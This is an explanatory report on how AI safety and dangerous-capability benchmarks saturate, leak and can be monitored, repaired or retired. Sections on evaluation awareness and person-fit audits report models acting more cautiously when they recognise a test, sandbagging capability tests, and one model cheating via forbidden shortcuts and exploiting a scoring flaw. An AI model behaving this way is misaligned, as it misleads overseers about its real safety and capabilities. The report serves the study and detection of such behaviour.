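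### Setting the alarm for the next generation

An alarm on today's precision goes off when the damage is already done. It makes more sense to watch the standard error that the benchmark will have at the ability of the next generation of models:

1. Choose the smallest difference in ability that matters for the decision, for example 0.5.
2. Convert it into a limit on the standard error. For a gap of 0.5 between two models to reach 1.96 standard errors, each model's own error can be at most 0.5 / (1.96 × √2), or 0.18.
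3. Estimate the next generation's ability, with a range, from the rises between past generations on a linked scale.
4. Calculate the standard error at the top of that range, and start writing new items if it exceeds the limit.

Suppose the best model on the uniform benchmark has an ability of 1.8. It scores 94% with a standard error of 0.14, well within the limit. If past generations have each added about 0.6, the next will reach 2.4, where the error is 0.21. If the largest past rise was 0.9, the top of the range is 2.7, where the error is 0.26. The alarm therefore goes off now, even though few people would call a score of 94% saturated.

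The limit of 0.18 is lenient, because a tester would detect a true gap of 0.5 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires a limit of about 0.13, which this benchmark has already exceeded. The fitted parameters are also uncertain, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of values.

When a developer uses a dangerous-capability test to rule out a danger, an alarm triggered by falling precision would come much too late. Suppose the developer treats any score below 50% on a set of hacking tasks as reassuring. If the tasks are identical, the test is most informative at a score of 50%, which is also where its scores stop being reassuring. The developer should instead set the alarm on the expected score, and begin writing harder tasks once the top of the forecast range reaches the threshold.

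The forecast of ability is the least reliable step, because refusal depends on developers' training choices and can fall as well as rise. Truong and colleagues estimated the safety ability of successive versions of GPT-3.5 in 2023. It rose from −0.63 in January to 0.79 in March and 0.99 in June, then dropped to 0.02 in November. Extending the trend from June would have predicted an ability near or above 1 and raised concern about the benchmark's ceiling, when the real problem was the model's falling safety ability. The researchers reconstructed this decline afterwards, and they point out that testers rarely rerun benchmarks on older versions or put successive versions on one scale. They also explain that statistical growth curves can follow a gradual trend but cannot anticipate a change in the training data or a new system prompt.

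### Testing whether an item has changed

The forecast also assumes that each item keeps its difficulty and discrimination. Psychometricians check for item parameter drift by refitting the item response model to each new cohort, linking the new scale to the old one through anchor items, and comparing each item's parameters in the two fits. A change in difficulty is evidence of drift if it is large compared with its standard error.

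With few new models, the error in an item's re-estimated difficulty is very large. If an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and eight new models have abilities equal to its difficulty, which is the best possible case, the standard error of the new difficulty is 0.47 even when the tester knows those abilities exactly. If the models are two units above the item, the standard error is 1.1, which is larger than a real change of one unit. If all eight models pass, as they probably would on a leaked item, no finite difficulty fits the results best.

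Tests of differential item functioning avoid fitting every item twice. They compare models that have the same ability but belong to different groups, and ask whether one group passes the item more often. For a suspected leak, the groups are models trained before and after the item became public. A common version is a logistic regression for each item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for the older group and 1 for the newer one. If β₂ differs from zero while β₃ does not, the item has become easier or harder for models of the same ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the item's discrimination has changed as well.

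Suppose 4 of 10 older models pass an item, while 8 of 10 newer models with the same ability pass it. The odds of passing are six times as high for the newer group. But if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time.

A significant result can also have a cause other than leakage. Truong and colleagues note that language models vary much more than human examinees do. They differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these differences may affect one item more than others. For example, models that reason before they answer may respond differently from other models to a prompt that hides a request in a cipher, even if the prompt never leaked.

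Both methods compare whole cohorts, whereas a cumulative sum (CUSUM) updates with every new model. The tester takes the model's result on an item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), subtracts the pass probability that the old parameters predict and a small allowance, and adds the remainder to the item's total. The tester resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and flags the item when the total reaches a set limit. Small deviations in the same direction therefore add up, while chance variation tends to cancel out.

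Change-point methods look back over the same sequence of results. They fit one pass rate before a candidate date and another after it, and search for the date that gives the best fit. The search makes false alarms more likely, since some date will always look best. A tester who knows when the items became public can avoid this by testing only that date.

### Too few new models

Suppose the old parameters give each of eight new models an even chance of passing an item, and the tester uses an allowance of 0.25. Each pass adds 0.25 to the running sum and each failure subtracts 0.75. With a limit of 2, the alarm goes off within eight models only if all eight pass. That happens by chance once in 256 cases, or for about 1.6 items in a benchmark of 400.

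One or two false alarms would be tolerable, but the calculation is optimistic, partly because it assumes that the models' ability is close to the item's difficulty. If each model has an 80% chance of passing an item, all eight will pass about 17% of the time, or on about 67 of 400 items. Most items on an old refusal benchmark are even easier for new models, so all eight passing an item is no evidence that it leaked.

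The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. If the eight models are four pairs, and both members of a pair always respond the same way, all eight will pass an item that each has a 50% chance of passing one time in 16, or on 25 items. New models from one developer often share a base model or training data, and some developers train on the outputs of other companies' models.

A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem, because it takes longer to catch real leaks. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across 400 items below 5% requires 13 independent passes in a row. If a leak raises the chance of passing from 50% to 90%, all eight models will pass only 43% of the time, so even the lenient rule misses more than half of such leaks. Item-by-item monitoring might work for a benchmark run on hundreds of models every year, but with only a handful of leading models to compare, it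 mostly produces a list of items to read.

### Leaks that look like progress

If every item leaks to a similar degree, testing more models would not help either. Lowering every item's difficulty by one unit has the same effect on the results as raising every new model's ability by one unit. No analysis of the response matrix alone can therefore distinguish a benchmark that has leaked this evenly from a safer generation of models.

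Esposito and Zhang express the difference between the two kinds of decline in a simple formula:

score = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's real quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how many items still discriminate between leading models. As models improve, B falls and the noise grows. Halving B doubles the typical noise and quadruples its variance. A leak also reduces B, and it raises ξ as well. A tester can average out noise with more items or repeated runs, but repeating the test does not reduce the bias. The formula is theoretical and its parts have no measured values, but it explains why a very precise score can still be wrong.

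Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases of test items leaking into the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues studied 11 general benchmarks and report, as one of their main findings, that many items were contaminated, though their 12 models are a small sample for telling a leaked item from an ordinary easy one. Esposito and Zhang expect easy items to leak first, since specialists write the hard ones under more controlled conditions. That seems plausible for science questions. On a refusal benchmark, the hard items may well leak first, because people share the prompts that defeat safeguards and have little reason to share the others.

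The missing evidence has to come from items that could not have leaked. Suppose a maintainer publishes 300 items and keeps 100 private, with the same mix of harms and the same difficulty for models that predate publication. If later models do better on the public items than on the private ones, the public items have become easier relative to the private ones. Pooling the items also reduces the number of models needed. For a model that passes about 80% of both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points. Averaging over eight independent models reduces the error to 1.6 points, so a leak that raised public scores by five points would be easy to detect.

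This comparison cannot show which items leaked. The private set has to be built before publication, because one built later cannot be matched to how models originally scored on the public items. The comparison also misses training on prompts of the same general kind, because that raises both scores.

### Models that recognise the test

Keeping test items private does not prevent evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can notice that a scenario looks artificial even if it has never seen the item before. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use, its score rises but users are no safer. OpenAI states in its research on situationally aware reasoning that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour.

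*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Differences in benchmark scores between this year's Chinese models and last year's may therefore reflect a change in awareness as well as any change in safety.

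Anthropic tracks evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal states, which can also reveal suspicions the model never writes down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares the company's figures for recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because a tester cannot correct a model's score knowing only how often the model suspects a test.

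A tester can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a cue. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The cue was one added line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
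| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding that one sentence to the prompt doubled the newer model's apparent improvement, from 23 points to 46. On a wider set of such tasks, without any added sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task that peralice gave it, so its low average may partly reflect skill at recognising traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It tested the added sentence in only one environment, and peralice chose that sentence because it had been the most telling change in an earlier experiment.

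A larger OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what most people fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

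Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the test's objective shifted success substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. This may also explain peralice's result, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the test's objective as well as showing that it is a test. However, the two studies used different companies' models and different tasks.

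If scores depend on how well a model guesses a test's objective, they can drift even when real behaviour stays the same. A generation of models that guesses more accurately will probably score higher than the previous one, and part of that improvement will come from the loss of an error rather than from greater safety. The size and direction of the bias would then vary between generations, so a tester cannot apply the same correction to every score.

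The worry with dangerous-capability tests is that a model will deliberately underperform, or sandbag. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes these tests as treating the model like a test-taker. It notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie deployment decisions to thresholds that such tests inform. A sandbagging model would keep its score below the threshold, and the benchmark would seem to have plenty of room for higher scores.

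OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, the question of whether test results carry over to real use. OpenAI uses fixed tests to measure known risks. It also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. A company with full access to its models thus relies on more than benchmark scores, and outside testers have few of these other sources of evidence.

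Benchmark maintainers should run some items in matched versions, with and without cues about the test's purpose, and track the difference in scores from one cohort to the next. If the difference grows while the benchmark score rises, the rise is suspect. A difference of zero is less reassuring than it seems, because a capable model may also recognise the version without cues as a test.

### Auditing the responses of one model

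Item response theory offers another check, which needs only the item parameters and one model's passes and fails. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising the pattern of results is for a model of that ability. The best-known version, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the results:

l₀ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. Subtracting the expected value of l₀ from l₀ and dividing the result by the standard deviation of l₀ gives l_z. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of passes and fails is improbable.

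Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. If it passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, l_z is 1.1. If it fails one easy item and passes one hard one, l_z falls to −1.1. If it fails two easy items and passes two hard ones, l_z is −3.2. The model's score is 50% in all three cases. Examiners use such statistics to look for cheating or careless answers that a total score would hide.

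Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the idea on 196 HarmBench items. They wrote system prompts that told models they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they normally are. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the kind of harm the model normally handled worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They set the cutoff so that the statistic would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

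Person-fit caught more than 90% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious on selected items, but only about a third of those in which it was extra cautious on every item. A model that becomes stricter on every item produces the same pattern of results as a model with higher ability, so nothing looks odd. The same problem occurs when a benchmark has leaked completely.

The researchers therefore added a second check, which estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares it with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. However the instruction was applied, at least one of the two checks flagged 94% to 97% of runs.

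These are good results for a first test, but each combination of wording and scope had only 10 or 11 runs. Even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%. The models were also following an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch because it could vary its responses more cleverly across datasets.

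A false-positive rate of 10% matters a lot when few models misbehave. If 5 models in 100 are selectively cautious, the statistic will catch about 5 of them and flag 9 or 10 honest ones, so a flagged model is still more likely to be honest than selectively cautious. The ability check requires an earlier estimate that the tester trusts, which doesn't exist for a new model, and it will also flag a model whose developer has really made it safer.

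Saturation also weakens the person-fit statistic, which depends on unexpected failures, because a model that passes every item has none. If models become cautious whenever they recognise a test, and their scores reach the ceiling as a result, their pattern of passes will look normal. A person-fit audit is therefore most useful on a benchmark that still has hard items.

Scores can also change because a provider has altered the model behind an unchanged name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared responses from hosted models with stored responses to the same items. After two months, one model's pass or fail result had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling. They conclude that the model's behaviour had changed. However, TruthfulQA's judge is sensitive to small differences in wording, and repeated collections from the same hosted model typically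 disagreed on 25% of items. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a steadier judge, they typically disagreed on 2.8%. To catch such changes, testers should store reference responses on a benchmark with a stable judge and repeat the collection early to learn how much disagreement is normal.

### Whether an early alarm is worth having

The case for an alarm is strongest when rising model ability causes the decline. Precision drops well before the score looks suspicious, the calculation takes almost no effort once the response matrix exists, and replacement items take longer to produce as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of a useful new item rises at an accelerating rate with the ability of leading models, because fewer and fewer people can write one. They also note that models overtook people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release. A maintainer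 who waits until scores reach the ceiling may spend much of the benchmark's remaining life recruiting specialists to write new items.

For benchmarks with fairly uniform items, such as SimpleSafetyTests, a simple rule may work nearly as well. If the maintainer starts writing new items whenever the best model passes 90%, they will usually be ready in time, without any statistical fitting. The case for this rule is weaker when a small group of hard items provides most of the remaining signal, or when faulty items hold the score down. A false alarm can also lead the maintainer to replace sound items, which wastes money and makes scores harder to compare over time.

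A deeper objection is that the most serious failures may involve behaviour that no item covers. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that its existing tests had not predicted, which occurred during internal use of a model built for long tasks. It paused internal use, rebuilt the safeguards, and wrote new tests based on the observed failures. Improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. An alarm on the precision of the old items would not have gone off, because those items tested other behaviour and nothing was wrong with their difficulty or discrimination.

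Monitoring is still useful despite these objections, but they limit what it should try to do. Forecasting precision from the fitted items takes little enough work to be routine. For leaks and evaluation awareness, preparing private items and matched versions in advance seems a better use of effort than setting statistical alarms for hundreds of separate items that only a few new models will ever be tested on.

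There is very little evidence on how well any alarm would have worked. Truong and colleagues write that forecasts of how a model's ability will develop are "essentially never recorded, let alone scored". Their GPT-3.5 example shows a decline in hindsight, Esposito and Zhang offer a theory, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested checks on individual models. None of them ran an alarm on a safety benchmark's past results to see whether it would have gone off in time.

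OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to forecasting when a benchmark will stop working, though it forecasts how a model will behave instead. OpenAI has a new model continue the openings of real conversations, then counts known kinds of bad behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions of how often 20 such behaviours would occur in real use, and it ran retrospective studies on other releases. Realistic conversations also seem to reduce evaluation awareness considerably. But the method covers only behaviours common enough to appear in ordinary traffic.

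Researchers could fairly easily test an alarm on past data from a benchmark with dated, item-level results. They would fit the items using only the models released before a certain date, record whether the alarm goes off, and then check how reliably the benchmark separates the models released in the following year. Repeating this for several dates and benchmarks would show how much warning the alarm gives and how often it is wrong. They should set the alarm's threshold before looking at the later models, and compare the alarm with the simple rule of acting at 90%. If the fitted items give no earlier or more reliable warning than that rule, maintainers don't need to fit them for this purpose.

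## Deciding whether to keep, repair or retire the benchmark

Whether to keep, repair or retire an aging benchmark depends on what its score is used for. A refusal test that can't rank the leading models may still catch a badly retrained one, so it makes more sense for a maintainer to decide separately for each use than to make one decision for the whole benchmark.

### A separate decision for each use

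1. List the decisions that the score informs.
2. Look for wrong labels, judge errors and leaks, and repair or drop the affected items, because these faults can spoil the score for every use.
3. For each decision, check the condition in the table.
4. Where the condition does not hold, repair the benchmark if a limited change would be enough. Otherwise stop using the score for that decision, but keep it for the others.

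| Use of the score | Keep the benchmark while | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the best models | the standard error at their ability is small compared with the gap that matters | add harder items or score responses more finely |
| Showing that a failure rate is below a limit | the items fairly sample the requests in question, and there are enough of them | add items, especially of the missing kinds |
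| Catching a relapse after retraining | sound models nearly always pass, and a damaged one would not | replace leaked items |
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | models fail, and a dangerous model would pass | build harder tasks, and meanwhile assume the danger or find other evidence |

A high saturation index is a good reason to start this review, but it concerns only the ranking of the top models.

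### No failures in 400 items

Suppose a model refuses all 400 requests in a refusal benchmark. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that grants one request in a thousand would get a perfect score about two times in three. If the true rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate:

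p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives no unsafe answers on a benchmark of n items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 400 items, the bound is about 0.75%, so a perfect score is compatible with up to 7,500 unsafe answers in a million similar requests. One failure raises the bound to 1.2%, two to 1.6%, and five to 2.6%.

A short benchmark makes it hard to show that even a good model meets a limit on its failure rate. If the limit is 0.75% and a model's true rate is 0.25%, it will complete 400 items without a failure only 37% of the time. With 2,000 items, the upper bound on the failure rate stays below 0.75% if the model fails no more than eight, which would happen about 93% of the time for the same model.

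The bound holds only for requests that the items fairly sample. Four hundred direct requests in English give no bound for requests in Bengali or for prompts that try to defeat the safeguards. The bound also applies to the average over all the items, not to each kind of harm. If only 20 of the 400 requests are about weapons, a perfect score on those 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on weapons requests.

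Other faults loosen the bound by amounts that are easy to calculate. If the 400 items are really 100 requests in four wordings each, and the model always treats the wordings alike, the bound is 3%. If instead the judge misses a fifth of unsafe responses, the bound rises from 0.75% to 0.94%. If a developer chooses the best-scoring of ten independent versions of a model that each fail 0.75% of the time, there is a 40% chance that the chosen version has a perfect score.

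### Catching a relapse after retraining

A developer that updates a model, or a customer that retrains one on its own documents, needs to know whether the new version complies with requests that the old one refused. A saturated benchmark helps with this check because the old version failed few of its items, which makes new failures easier to see.

Suppose a model fails an average of two out of 400 items per run (0.5%), and the tester investigates whenever a retrained version fails six or more. This gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. The check detects a rise in the failure rate to 3% in 98% of runs, but a rise to 1.5% in only 55%. Ten extra failures would be much less noticeable on a harder benchmark where the model already failed 100 items.

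Anthropic found such a slip in its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its responses. A relapse test should therefore cover both the bare model and the product, because a good system prompt can hide damage to the model itself.

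The benchmark should keep easy items about the most serious harms, even if no model has failed them for years. It also needs some private or freshly worded items, in case the model has memorized the published ones.

### Ranking models that pass everything

A saturated benchmark is least useful for ranking models, and people can misread close scores between two strong ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the disagreement over GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview to benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version released in April was much better at developing exploits.

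Adding harder items is the obvious way to repair a benchmark, but finer scoring sometimes works too. In one biological test, Anthropic has models predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. It used to report the best design and the prediction accuracy for all sequences, but later found that the median design and the accuracy for the top 5% of sequences separated recent models better. Anthropic now reports the new measures but still applies its thresholds to the old ones, so results stay comparable with those of earlier models and 57 human participants. Scoring consistency across repeated runs is another option if the budget allows it.

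If no harder items exist, a tester could try the method from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), which compared models' correct solutions to easy items. A judge compared pairs of full transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. The researchers used the known abilities of seven or eight models from the preceding six months to convert the judge's verdicts into an estimate of each newer model's ability. They then checked that estimate against the ability that item response theory gave for the same model on harder items.

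This pairwise judging cut the mean squared error about fivefold, from 1.37 for a guess based on the earlier models' average to 0.26. In units of ability, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5. The guess was easy to beat because newer models are usually stronger. Adding the normal half-yearly gain to it would have made the comparison fairer.

Predictions from simple features such as transcript length, from embeddings, or from a judge scoring one transcript at a time did worse, with errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the guess overall. Even pairwise judging was significantly better than the guess only in coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the models' reasoning raised its error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, which matters because providers often withhold that reasoning. Still, with the reasoning hidden, pairwise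 judging beat the guess for all six commercial models tested on coding.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics in early 2025, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models' measured ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text only about halved the error, so the judges' confusion over long transcripts can't fully explain it. Anyone using the method to rule out a dangerous ability would have been falsely reassured just as a more capable kind of model arrived.

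The study also measured capabilities rather than safe behaviour. A model's solution to a hacking task shows how it found the weakness, but a refusal may be a single polite sentence, so a judge comparing refusals might reward tone or length. Before using this method on a refusal benchmark, a tester would have to show that the comparisons predict which models comply with harder requests.

### Dangerous-capability tests outgrown in 2026

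Hacking tests ran short of hard tasks in 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six tasks in its main set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

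These results came with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. AISI keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, but acknowledges that it understates what models can do. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the time estimates. In a separate analysis of its private cyber tasks, AISI found that success rates kept rising with the token budget, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with larger budgets. Capped results are therefore useful for tracking progress, but they are weak evidence that a model is not dangerous, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

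AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks, where a model has up to 100 million tokens to carry out a long attack. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI is now building harder networks and adding active defences, which the existing ones lack. It warns that its results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

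Private testers reported the same problem. In Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, claims that the firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team had dismissed the benchmarks as "useless". Slater sells an alternative to such tests, and his claim is hard to reconcile with results on CyberGym, where Claude Opus 4.6 still failed a third of the tasks in February 2026. Constantin also reports that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process, which outsiders could not audit, for benchmarking leading models.

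Broader software tests hit a similar limit. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the long-term trend, some information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

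### Evidence that replaced the scores

Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also looked for signs that AI had doubled the pace of its research and did not find a sustained doubling, though many of the measures it used are confidential. In August, Anthropic had said it was less confident than before in rating this risk as low, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

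Anthropic has also built a new test, CoBench, from problems that its engineers had solved. The model receives the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Outsiders can hold the company to this figure, though they cannot run the test themselves.

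Surveys and interviews are harder to interpret than task scores. Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to help rule out risks from automated R&D for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one respondent never directly said the model had less than a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months. In a survey that small, one unclear answer makes a noticeable difference.

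METR now also relies less on its own tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, plus three tests of its own. The model did particularly well on a contest to train a small language model quickly, but METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step forward, based mainly on the same contest, another questionnaire and another interview. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it could review and edit the text. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a later report based on much more internal information.

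That later report shows how hard it can be to replace a saturated score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the report's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as a reason its model did not cross the threshold. The new estimate is just under a doubling, and its range extends well above that. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. A capability test with hard tasks left might not have settled the dispute, but it would have given both sides a common result to argue from.

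In biology, Anthropic supplements automated tests with exercises in which people use the model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated its help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic was reassured that no expert gave it a 4, but small changes between models are impossible to detect when three raters disagree this much. For Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their 16-hour plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. These exercises resemble a real threat more closely than a multiple-choice test does, but they are expensive and hard to repeat.

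### What to publish about an aging benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, and that designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A useful report on an aging benchmark could fit in a short table, like this one for an invented refusal benchmark with 400 items.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
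| Use, cohort and date | Ranking leading models; 40 models with exact versions and settings; December 2026 |
| Failures by the five strongest models | 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 |
| 95% intervals for the failure rate | 0.1% to 1.8% for the best model; 1.0% to 4.2% for the fifth |
| Items with no variance among these five | 376, all of them passed |
| Information at the ability of these models | 5% of its peak; standard error about 0.30 |
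| Retirement rule, fixed at launch | Stop ranking models when this standard error exceeds 0.18 in two successive releases |

The headline scores for these five models would be between 97.8% and 99.5%. The table shows that only 24 items still separate the models and that most differences between adjacent scores come from one or two failures. It also shows that all five models have low failure rates on requests like these, so the benchmark may still be useful for checking that a model's failure rate is low.

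Exact model versions matter because models with the same name can differ, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview did. For a capability test, the settings should include the token budget and the number of attempts, because a score under AISI's cap measures something different from a score without it.

Developers should fix the retirement rule in advance, because once they have seen the results they have a reason to keep flattering tests and discount awkward ones. Mowshowitz complains that the biological results for Claude Mythos 5.2 don't make clear what higher number would have crossed the next threshold. He agrees that the model did not cross it, but doubts that the method would show in advance when a later model was about to. A rule for a dangerous-capability test should therefore specify the score at which the test stops being reassuring and what the developer will do then. Waiting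 for two successive releases, as in the table, is reasonable for a ranking but too slow when a single model could be dangerous.

### The case against early retirement

The main drawback of retiring a benchmark is losing comparisons over many years. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models beat that trend as well. AISI could see this acceleration because it had run many generations of models on similar tasks under the same token cap. If it had started a new test each time the best models did well, it would have had to link the versions through shared models or items.

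Updating a test can also change its results. Anthropic recently revised its virology test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it could judge them because it had run both models on both versions. A maintainer who retires the old version too early can't make that comparison.

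An old benchmark may still distinguish between the small, cheap models that companies build products on. Running it costs little, since the items, judge and past results already exist. A replacement may contain wrong labels and gaps in coverage that testers will take years to find.

The main reason to retire a benchmark promptly is that people keep trusting a familiar score. A maintainer can avoid much of this problem by removing the saturated benchmark from headline averages and rankings but still running it to check for relapses. This continues the long record without letting another half-point gain count as progress.

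This compromise only makes sense if the score still measures something useful. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that could evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so the test is far from saturated. But Anthropic doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically, because the grading can reject valid approaches and accept useless ones. Comparisons between such scores would be misleading over any number of years, so a long record is not a reason to keep the test.
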